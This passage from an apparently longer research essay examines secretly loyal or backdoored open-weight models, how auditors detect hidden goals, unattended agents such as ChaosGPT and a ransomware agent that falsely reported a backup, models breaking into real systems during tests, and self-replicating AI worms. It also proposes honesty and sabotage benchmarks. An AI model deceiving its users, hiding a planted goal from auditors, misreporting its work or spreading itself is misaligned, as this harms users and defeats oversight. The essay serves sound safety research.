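| 7 billion, no contrast examples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

The deception was almost entirely limited to its target with contrast examples, but without them it spread to other politicians, mostly ones with similar politics, as though the model had learned to support a whole political camp. The grader somewhat overcounted loyalty in these conversations, so the true rate of spread may have been nearer 13% than 19%.

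A small failure rate can still matter to a maker who needs to stay hidden. If the 7-billion-parameter model became popular and had 10,000 conversations that resembled its cue, it would act wrongly in about 150 of them. The version without contrast examples would do so in about 2,200. A user who published just one of those conversations might expose the maker.

Training also hardly changed how these models behaved in ordinary conversations. Their average KL divergence from the originals was below 0.006, while Young accepted abliterated models with a divergence of up to 0.1. The two studies measured divergence differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a model can pass the kind of check hobbyists rely on and still serve someone other than its user.

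Clarke and colleagues' results also suggest that makers can confine broad misalignment. Training on risky financial advice made a model misaligned on every kind of prompt. When the researchers added a cue and more varied data, the misalignment appeared only when the cue was present. But in the experiment where misalignment rose to 15.7%, a prompt that merely resembled the cue produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained model.

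A study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that a model trained on another model's output can pick up its traits, including misalignment, even when the output looks harmless and is unrelated to those traits. This happened only when both models shared a base model. A maker who used a secretly loyal model to write training data for their next model might therefore unintentionally pass on some of its deceptive habits.

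A model that deceives only its intended targets can still serve its maker unreliably. Lamerton and Roger's models missed about three in ten opportunities to serve their principal, and did worse in conversations that differed more from their training. That might be good enough for propaganda, where the maker can tolerate many failures, but it would be too unreliable for a coup.

These experiments also didn't test whether a secretly loyal model would be honest with its maker. A model can't easily verify that a user is its maker, because anyone can type the maker's name. If the maker trains it to deny its loyalty to everyone, it will presumably deny it to the maker too. The maker could give it a password, but then anyone who learned the password could get the model to reveal its loyalty. Keeping a model honest with one person while it deceives everyone else is probably harder than keeping it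 honest with whoever is using it, which is all an ordinary fraudster needs.

### Auditing a model for hidden goals

The simplest way to look for a hidden loyalty is to use the model and see whether it misbehaves. This works badly if the behaviour is rare. Suppose the payment-software model leaves a weakness in one of every 100,000 jobs. An auditor who checks 1,000 typical jobs has about a 1% chance of finding a weakness, even if they would notice any that was there.

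Auditors can improve their chances of finding the loyalty by asking about it directly or by constructing situations likely to reveal it. Lamerton and Roger tried five such techniques on their models, along with Petri, a program in which one AI model audits another. They varied how much the auditor knew.

- Auditors who knew only that the model might have a hidden goal, or a secret loyalty, found nothing with the five techniques.
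- Auditors who also knew what kind of situation activated the loyalty still found nothing.
- Auditors who knew the politician's name, but not the situation, got a result in at most 17% of attempts, and usually in far fewer.

Petri couldn't reliably distinguish the trained models from the originals at any of these levels. When the auditor knew both the politician and the situation, trained models showed the loyalty in 40% to 50% of Petri's audits. But the smallest original model, which had no loyalty training, gave answers that looked loyal in 70%. Each combination of model and level of knowledge had only 20 audits, but the results show why an auditor needs an unmodified model for comparison.

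An auditor could work through a list of likely principals and situations. A deliberate loyalty is in one way easier to search for than an accidental goal, because it has to benefit somebody, and the auditor can guess who might have had the motive and the means. But the number of audits grows quickly. Testing 50 possible principals in 100 situations, with 20 audits of each combination, would take 100,000 audits.

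Deception is much easier to detect with access to more than the model's answers. In an exercise that Marks and colleagues published in 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Simple probes that read a model's internal activity have also detected backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*, although Lamerton and Roger note that probes might not work if the maker trained the model to resist detection.

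Training data can also reveal a maker's deception. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate samples of their data for suspicious content. When about an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was. Finding one poisoned conversation could be enough to start an investigation. But a company that downloads a finished model usually doesn't have the data, and a dishonest maker has no reason to supply it.

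However, the company can often obtain the original model and compare the two. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave an original model and its fine-tuned version the same web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and compared their internal activity over the first few tokens. The average difference contained clear traces of the fine-tuning. When they added a stronger version of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activity, the model produced text like its fine-tuning data, whatever the user had asked for. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke with something like a cake recipe.

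The researchers then gave these traces to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with each pair of models. An agent without the traces identified 39%, even with 50 exchanges. The traces remained readable when the researchers used an earlier version of the original model for comparison, so an auditor may not need the exact original.

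This is promising for anyone who downloads a modified open-weight model, but a careful maker may be able to avoid detection. The subject of the training is also easier to learn than its details, which the agent described well for only 30% of the models. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting to a narrow set of examples, and found that more varied training data left much weaker traces. Ordinary chat training left few or none. The agent might therefore do much worse on a model that was also trained for general use, as a popular coding assistant probably would be.

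| Method | What the auditor needs | Can a company that downloads the model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and staged situations | Only the model | Yes, but it rarely works without knowing the principal |
| Checking the training data | The data | Rarely |
| Comparing internal activity | Both sets of weights | Usually, if the maker names the original truthfully |
| Checking the model's work | The work, and someone able to judge it | Yes |

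A company that rents a model over the internet is in a worse position because it can't see the weights, but it can still check the model's work. A reviewer who finds a security hole in the payment software can fix it without knowing whether the model put it there on purpose. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* argues that robust monitoring of this sort can limit a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions.

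The reviewer may also be an AI model, which someone could tamper with too. According to the same agenda, Bowers and colleagues (2026) found that 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier designed to catch dangerous requests and answers. The payments company would therefore do better to get its reviewing model from a different supplier, ideally one whose model isn't derived from the same original model.

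## Models released to pursue goals without an operator

A secretly loyal model still serves its maker, but someone could instead give a model a goal and the means to pursue it, then leave it running with nobody in charge. By the earlier calculation, an attacker with nothing to lose will accept a model of any reliability. Even so, few attackers would gain anything by deliberately making a model disobedient or dishonest.

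### ChaosGPT

The best-known attempt is ChaosGPT, which appeared on YouTube in April 2023. Its creator used Auto-GPT, a free program that has a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, the goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* adds that the model was given the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The user switched on "continuous mode", which lets the program carry on without approval. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* quotes the warning that the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

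ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. It concluded that it needed more power to get such a weapon, and that it should gain that power by legally manipulating people on Twitter. It also enlisted a second AI agent to research weapons, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then planned to deceive the agent into ignoring its programming. This didn't work, and ChaosGPT went back to searching on its own. By the time Vice reported on the experiment, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

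ChaosGPT achieved so little partly because it could only search the web, handle files, run code, talk to other agents and tweet. A more capable model could do harm with those tools, but ChaosGPT used GPT-3.5, which could look up information about a bomb but had no workable plan for getting one. It also announced that humanity must be eliminated, which was unlikely to attract human helpers. And it ran through OpenAI's service, so its creator didn't hold the weights and OpenAI could have cut it off at any time.

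ChaosGPT obeyed its user throughout. It played the assigned character, worked towards the assigned goals and explained each step. Its instructions were destructive, but there is no sign that anyone had trained the model to disobey. The second agent refused to cooperate. Using an abliterated model could have avoided that refusal, but it would not have given ChaosGPT a bomb or more than its 19 followers.

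### Assigned, trained and unchosen goals

ChaosGPT's goals were written in its instructions, where anyone with access could read them. Replacing them with a harmless request would have ended the campaign. The underlying model was the same one that other customers used for ordinary tasks such as homework.

A maker could also train a hidden destructive goal into the weights, much like a secret loyalty, except that the goal needn't benefit anybody. A model trained to corrupt any database it can reach might keep doing so under new instructions, and every copy would have the same tendency. Training in such a goal takes far more work than typing a prompt. Auditors also couldn't narrow their search for it by asking who stood to gain.

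Sometimes nobody chose the model's goal. It can arise from emergent misalignment, or from an agent rewriting its own instructions as it works. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a blogger describes an agent that published a personal attack on them. A commentator quoted there calls the agent's configuration "very tame" and points out that nobody had told it to be malicious. Even after the agent's operator came forward, the blogger couldn't tell whether the operator had steered it towards the attack or it had edited its own goals in a way that led to the attack. The blogger thinks the answer makes little practical difference, since an agent that can drift into harassment by itself would be easy to push into it deliberately.

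An assigned task can also lead to harm that nobody chose. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several Anthropic models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had set the task but hadn't meant the models to attack real targets. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. This looks more like excessive devotion to a task than rebellion, and it could get worse when nobody is watching.

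These cases can all look the same to the victim, who finds only a ruined database. An investigator who recovers the agent's instructions can recognise an openly assigned goal. If they also have the weights, they can run a copy of the model under harmless instructions. If the copy still attacks databases, the habit probably came from training, though the test wouldn't show whether anyone intended it.

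### Who would want a less obedient model?

Four kinds of people might plausibly release a model and leave it to run.

| Who releases the model | Would they gain by removing its obedience? | Would they gain by removing its honesty towards them? | What would they lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who wants indiscriminate destruction | Only by making it harder to call off | No | The chance to correct a failing plan |
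| A prankster | No | No | The joke |
| Someone who wants AI freed from human control | Yes, since this is the aim | No | Any say in what the model does next |
| A criminal who wants software that runs unattended | Only by stopping it from obeying other people | No | The money |

Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may not care who dies, and may not mind dying too. But they still want a particular result, which takes a lot of competent work to achieve. Most of the things a model could do instead of following its instructions are harmless, so a disobedient model would probably be less destructive. A dishonest model would also hinder the attacker. For example, if it falsely told a cult that its pathogen was ready, the cult would release something that doesn't work.

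Attackers who release a model to act on its own do have one good reason to weaken its obedience, because an obedient model can be told to stop. Police who seized the computer could stop it, and so could the person who launched it, after a change of heart. Someone worried about this might train the model to keep pursuing its original goal whatever anybody said later. This would keep what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call static alignment and give up dynamic alignment. But then nobody could correct a bad plan. ChaosGPT planned to tweet, and someone who had trained it this way could not have changed that plan.

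People who think AI systems ought to be free are the only ones on the list who object to obedience itself. They have no obvious reason to make the model dishonest, and would presumably want it to be frank about its wishes. It isn't clear what they would be freeing, because a model that no longer follows instructions acts on whatever other dispositions its training left, including any it picked up from the examples they used to train away its obedience. Anyone else with the original weights could also go on using an obedient copy. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of someone releasing a capable model trained this way, so it's hard to say how it would behave.

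Pranksters are likely to put in the least effort. Retraining a model to be disobedient takes work, and the retrained model might not do anything funny. Pranksters are dangerous mainly because they may release a model without thinking about what happens if it works.

### Criminals who leave an agent running

Criminals want money, so a model's faithfulness still matters to them after they stop watching it. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security firm Sysdig considers the first documented extortion operation that a language model ran from beginning to end. The agent broke into one server, used it to attack a company's production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no human was at the keyboard. When a login failed, the agent diagnosed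 the fault and fixed it within 31 seconds, which Clark thinks is much too fast for a person.

The agent was very good at breaking things, but it served its operator badly:

- It created a random encryption key, displayed it once, and never saved it or sent it anywhere. Nobody could restore the records, even if the company paid.
- It stated that it had already backed up the data it was about to delete. Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.
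- The payment address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation. It is also a working wallet with 737 transactions. Either the operator really controls it, or the model produced the address from memory and any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

Clark can't tell which explanation of the address is right, because Sysdig never saw the operator's instructions. The report also doesn't identify the model or establish whether anyone had modified it. The lost key looks like incompetence, and the backup looks like false reporting. The model probably wasn't sabotaging the attack to help the victim, since a model trying to protect the company probably wouldn't have destroyed its records.

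A person who checked the work before the deletion could have caught the missing key. The spies who used Claude in 2025 checked its findings, so they could tolerate its fabrications. A criminal who leaves an agent alone avoids that work but needs a more reliable model, which criminals don't currently seem to have. ZeroFox, another security company, says that autonomous agents are unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that don't work. It hadn't seen anyone selling ready-made kits for such attacks, and it expects the next campaign to come from an unknown or low-reputation group, not a leading gang. That makes sense because an established gang depends on victims believing that payment will get their data back.

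The agent may still have had an operator even if there was "no human at the keyboard." It set up the first server to contact the attacker's machine every half hour, so somebody, or at least some other program, was presumably waiting for those connections.

Criminals may have one reason to limit a model's obedience. The agent acted on text that the target presented to it, and did so again in sessions weeks apart. Defenders might exploit that, as researchers did when they tricked an Artex agent into attacking its own machine. A criminal would therefore want a model that ignores instructions from strangers. But that model would still obey the criminal, and legitimate companies also want their agents to obey only them.

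Criminals still seem to change only a model's refusals. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes an attacker who gave up on a censored model and switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. More often, attackers told the model that they had permission, and it complied.

Some malware runs unattended but relies on someone else's model. CircleID's *AI-Powered Malware Evolves* describes Google's discovery of PROMPTFLUX, which uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code while it runs. Its author wrote the requests in advance, so the model still follows a person's instructions, and the program would lose this ability if Google blocked its access. Malware that included its own model would not depend on a provider's access.

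### Models that copy themselves

Researchers have built programs that carry their own model. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. Older worms exploit weaknesses chosen in advance, so defenders can stop them by repairing those weaknesses. Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* reports that researchers at the University of Toronto and the security firm CleverHans built a worm that uses a language model to work out how to attack each machine it finds. According to CleverHans, compromised machines give the worm computing power or a base for further attacks. The attacker pays nothing extra for each new infection.

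It is less certain whether such a worm could run on cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested this at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that they split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran slowly. They then put a worm on one of eight simulated devices and told it to spread and set up a working model on each of the others. Among the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2 managed every step, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials, but it is too large to run on such devices. Smaller models could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would catch up with GLM-5.2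 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

According to Nolan, Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the researchers had explicitly told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The missing login is a serious limitation, since getting into a machine is often the hard part. The instruction to spread is a weaker objection if the worry is about attackers, who can type the same instruction. But it makes the experiment another case of a model obeying an assigned goal, and the experiment gives no evidence that a model would start copying itself unprompted.

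Progress has been quick. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five frontier models on RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks related to self-replication, and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many components. An open-weight model has now completed the whole self-replication sequence in at least a simplified setting, though the tests are too different to compare directly.

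Zhou and Freeman expect a worm of this kind to double in number every few days. If it doubled every three days and nothing slowed it, it would spread from one device to about a million in 20 doublings, or 60 days. To stop it from growing, defenders would have to clean about a fifth of the infected devices every day. That should be feasible for computers that a company manages, but much harder for smart ovens whose owners don't know anything is wrong.

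An obedient model released as a worm would still obey, but that might not help anyone. Someone who reached one copy could perhaps tell it to stop, but the other copies would keep running. The person who launched the worm would have the same problem if they changed their mind.

Unattended copies might drift away from what the person who released them wanted, since nobody removes faulty copies from strangers' devices. Their weights can't drift, because every copy has the same ones. But the researchers also let small models leave notes for later copies, and success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If copies had different notes, the notes that helped them spread would become the most common, whether or not they also served the original purpose. A worm told to steal passwords could gradually become one that mostly spreads. This is speculative,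 and the experiments didn't test for it.

### How many people would do this?

"Misuse" covers two different dangers. People who already have power may use AI to get more of it, as in the coups discussed earlier, and people who were once too weak to do much damage may become able to do a lot. Anyone who would release a destructive model and walk away most likely belongs to the second group.

How dangerous such people are depends on what they want, whether they would act on it, and what resources they have. Many people hold extreme views, but far fewer act on them, and those who do often fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried seriously to produce biological weapons and failed, although it killed people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A group like that has the motive and some money but lacks skill.

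Of the three factors, resources can change fastest. A cult can't easily double its membership in a month, but it can download a much better model the day it comes out. Clark argues that ransomware no longer requires much skill from its operator, because the agent supplies it. The lost key is a good reason to discount this claim a little. An inept operator may not notice the agent's mistakes, which probably protects many potential victims.

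The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" thought experiment shows why small numbers might not be reassuring. Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from a battery and two pieces of glass. Most people wouldn't, but somebody would, and cities couldn't survive even a tiny fraction of the population trying it. Open-weight models are nowhere near that dangerous yet, and they also help defenders, so the risk depends on whether attack becomes easier faster than defence does. But ChaosGPT shows that when a destructive experiment costs almost nothing, someone will try it quickly, even if only to make a video.

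In the earlier illustration, a hundred people run modified models without caring whether the models stay under control. If each has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is about 10%, but if each has a 2% chance, it is about 87%. The total risk therefore depends heavily on how competent these people and their models are.

This calculation treats the hundred attempts as independent, which they wouldn't be, because most of these people would use the same few models. If the best open-weight model can't do the job, nearly all the attempts will fail. Once a model can, several attempts might succeed within a short time, and its developer couldn't recall it. A long run of failures like ChaosGPT is therefore weak evidence about what will happen after such a model comes out.

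## What tests of modified models measure and leave out

Several benchmarks now systematically test open-weight models before and after tampering. They are designed mainly to check whether safeguards survive, so the results reveal little about whether the models stay obedient and honest toward the attacker.

### What the benchmarks score

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. Six train the model on harmful material, two train it on harmless text from books, and one manipulates its internal representation of the prompt. The nine do not include abliteration, the method hobbyists use most.

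The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an AI grader that rates how compliant, specific and convincing each answer is, on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions. For nearly every pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 different settings, discarded those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth, and kept the remaining setting with the highest harm score. Every model scored above 0.74 for harm under the most harmful attack against it.

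Without the limit on lost ability, one Qwen model fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. Hossain and colleagues reasonably assume that an attacker wouldn't want such a model. An attacker wouldn't want a model that lies to them either, but TamperBench has no limit on lying. None of the 13 tests in its software measures honesty toward the operator, sabotage or hidden goals. The closest is IFEval, which measures instruction-following, but the main results don't include it.

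Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, tested eleven models every 100 steps during 500 steps of harmful training. If *S* is a model's safety and *C* its ability at step *t*, their measure of resistance over *T* steps is

∫₀ᵀ *S*(*t*) *C*(*t*) d*t*.

Testing along the way is a good idea, because models sometimes recovered temporarily before getting worse again. But the safety score, *S*, is the share of biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, so it would rise if the model deliberately gave its operator wrong answers. That makes sense for someone worried about bioweapons, but a test of faithfulness would have to count the same behaviour as a failure.

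TamperTest includes TruthfulQA but averages it with two other tests to get *C*. A 15-point fall on TruthfulQA alone would lower *C* by only five points, and a loss of knowledge could lower it by the same amount. Each test also uses only 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The TruthfulQA losses that Arditi and colleagues found after abliteration were all smaller than this margin.

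The Safety Gap Toolkit, by Dombrowski and colleagues, uses 1,111 dangerous questions about biology, chemistry and hacking to test whether a model complies. It measures dangerous knowledge separately, with multiple-choice questions that are mostly harmless in themselves. It also scores the quality of the model's answers to 100 trivia questions. Llama models that originally complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests complied with up to 95% after tampering, and their knowledge barely changed.

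*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study, tests two ways of tampering with three small open-weight models without training them. One combines malicious standing instructions with a prewritten opening for the answer, and the other deletes the refusal signal. Safeguards designed to resist harmful training remained brittle, and the rate of harmful responses rose substantially, though this rate again doesn't measure honesty.

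### What these scores can miss

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate how dangerous a model is by multiplying its knowledge by its compliance. A model that answers 80% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and complies with 95% of dangerous requests scores 0.76. It would get the same score if all its answers to those requests were subtly false. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is too high if a model is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

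Graders of harmful answers don't fully close this gap. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* describes a case in which an automated attack turned a request for help with deceiving a doctor into a vague question about a fictional character. The StrongREJECT grader still gave the answer a high harm score, because it has limited ability to judge whether an answer would achieve the original goal.

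In the toolkit's own results, fine-tuning lowered the quality of the models' trivia answers by 10 to 30 percentage points but hardly changed their accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests. Abliteration had little effect on either. Someone who looked only at multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the two methods did equally little damage.

An average honesty score can hide rare changes, just as the average divergence used by editing tools can. Suppose the original and modified models each fail at ten of every 1,000 jobs and could cover up each failure. The original admits nine of its failures and the modified model admits one. If both report honestly on the other 990 jobs, their overall honesty rates are 99.9% and 99.1%, a difference of less than one point, even though the share of failures admitted has fallen from 90% to 10%.

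*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to a proper test. It measured deception in two open-weight models before and after training, and included versions trained only on good data. In one experiment, a Qwen model trained on ordinary data with 5% wrong medical answers mixed in deceived in 25.0% of cases, compared with 18.9% for a version trained on the ordinary data alone. Both versions scored 81.5% on school mathematics, so testing that ability would not have revealed the difference.

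Their results also show why a control is necessary. An unmodified Llama model deceived in 26.9% of cases. Training on correct medical answers lowered this to 22.2%, while training on severely wrong ones raised it to 34.5%. The wrong answers seem to add about eight points compared with the unmodified model, but they add twelve compared with the model given similar training on correct answers.

But the evidence is uneven. With 5% wrong answers, the Llama model deceived less often than its control. Hu and colleagues trained models on bad advice rather than on compliance with harmful requests, so their study can't show how removing refusals affects honesty.

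### Honesty tests that could help

Researchers could reuse some existing tests, such as MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, which is still in use. The best models now score about 96% on the 500 private questions behind Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard. Older open-weight models score much lower, with Llama 3.1 405B at 61% and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 at 45%. A high starting score is fine here because the aim is to detect a fall.

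The main problem is that MASK counts lies an operator would mind together with lies an operator might want. In 27% of the private questions, the standing instructions give the model some facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. If the operator wrote those instructions, a model that lies is obeying the operator. Another 12% are requests for disinformation.

Removing a model's refusals can also lower its MASK score without making it less honest. MASK counts evasive answers as honest, and Scale Labs reports that models evade or show no clear belief in roughly 25% to 35% of cases. Suppose a model tells the truth in 40% of cases, lies in 30% and evades in 30%, for a score of 70%. If tampering removes the evasions but keeps the ratio of truth to lies, the model will tell the truth in 57% of cases and lie in 43%. Its score drops by 13 points even though it is no more likely to lie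 when it answers. Researchers should therefore report truths, lies and evasions separately.

To address the risk of losing control of a model, xAI at one point made release conditional on a lying rate below 50% on MASK. The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That seems right for hidden goals, which MASK doesn't test for. The objection is weaker when the question is whether a fraudster can trust a model's reports.

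*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of deception much better, though only in software work. In half of its 720 test cases, the user asks for something impossible, such as proof from a few tests that a program has no defects. The model counts as deceiving the user if it recognises the problem but presents the task as achievable. If it doesn't recognise the problem, the researchers record a failure of ability. In the other half, the user asks for help misleading somebody else, for example by inventing test results.

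Without any added reward or pressure, seven recent models deceived the user in about 50% of the first kind of case and helped the user deceive others in about 64% of the second. An attacker would want rates of 0% and 100%. If tampering changed the rates to 20% and 94%, the model would be much more useful to an attacker, but the average of the two would still be 57%.

Covert underperformance is harder to test. Hu and colleagues used DeceptionBench, which includes a score for it. The percentages they report are consistent with only about 33 questions, so a single answer would move the score by about three points. The score also relies on the model's written reasoning to reveal that the model knew a better answer.

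*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests of whether models sabotage research. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers found that all were false alarms, mostly because the models had given reasonable justifications for their choices. Two Claude models also often refused to help with the research. This would complicate comparing a model before and after tampering, since a model that refuses a job can't sabotage it.

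*Telling FIBS* tested models that had been trained to have hidden goals, and told an AI judge each model's goal before the judge decided whether the model was denying it. Nobody could give a judge that information about an ordinary modified model. But models with planted goals could be used to check whether a test can find hidden goals at all. Without that check, a finding of no hidden goals would be very weak evidence that a model has none.

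### A more decisive test

A better test would use several versions of one open-weight model. Researchers would remove one version's refusals by abliteration, train another on plain answers to harmful requests, and train a third with a reward for compliance. They should use an attacker's usual checks to choose which copy of each version to test, because a real attacker would keep a copy that complied and seemed capable without knowing whether it was honest.

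The controls should match the tampering. For the trained versions, researchers would train another copy on the same amount of harmless data, with the same method and settings. For abliteration, which involves no training, they could delete a random direction instead of the refusal direction. They would also need a few copies trained to underperform or pursue a hidden goal, to confirm that the tests can detect these faults.

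Each version would then get separate scores:

- **Obedience:** whether the model follows harmless instructions, including instructions to stop or change course.
- **Honest reporting:** whether it admits to its operator that a job failed when the operator is pressing for good news.
- **Covert underperformance:** whether it does worse at a job when told that the purpose is criminal. The jobs themselves should be harmless and have answers that researchers can check, such as adding up a spreadsheet.
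- **Hidden goals:** whether it pursues an aim that nobody gave it, especially when it seems that nobody is watching.

The numbers below are invented to show how two possible results would differ.

| Score | Original | Harmless training | Refusals removed, faithfulness survives | Refusals removed, only compliance survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 5% | 12% | 93% | 93% |
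| General ability | 70% | 69% | 68% | 68% |
| Follows harmless instructions | 85% | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| Admits failure under pressure | 80% | 78% | 77% | 52% |
| Correct work, innocent purpose | 75% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Correct work, criminal purpose | 74% | 73% | 73% | 55% |
| Pursues an aim nobody gave it | 1% | 1% | 1% | 6% |

The two modified models look almost identical in the first three rows, the only ones TamperBench could measure, but differ in the fourth. Compared with harmless training, removing the refusals lowers honesty by 1 point in one model and by 26 points in the other. The second model also does 19 points worse when the purpose appears criminal, which incompetence wouldn't explain.

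A test might find that a model admits fewer failures but works equally well on harmful and innocent jobs. The tampering would then have damaged its honesty without causing sabotage. Such a model would suit a hacker who can check every password, but not a fraudster who relies on its reports. If the model also did worse at innocent jobs, the cause might be a general loss of ability.

The original model may refuse many of the criminal jobs, so researchers should compare the versions only on jobs that every version attempts, and report refusals separately. People should also check any sabotage that an AI grader flags.

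The test would have to be large to detect rare betrayals. In the fraudster's ten-step job, the difference between 99% and 98% reliability per step decided whether the crime was profitable. Researchers would need about 2,300 independent jobs for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in betrayals from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. MASK has only 1,500 questions in total. Most of the jobs should also involve a failure that the model could hide, because ordinary successes would obscure any difference between the versions.

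That is a lot of testing, but a good part of the work is already done. Hossain and colleagues ran more than 6,000 training attempts to find the most harmful version for each of 189 pairings of model and attack. Their software is public and lets other researchers add tests, so they could measure the honesty of those 189 versions without designing new attacks. They would still have to add abliteration and larger models, since emergent misalignment seems to affect larger models more.
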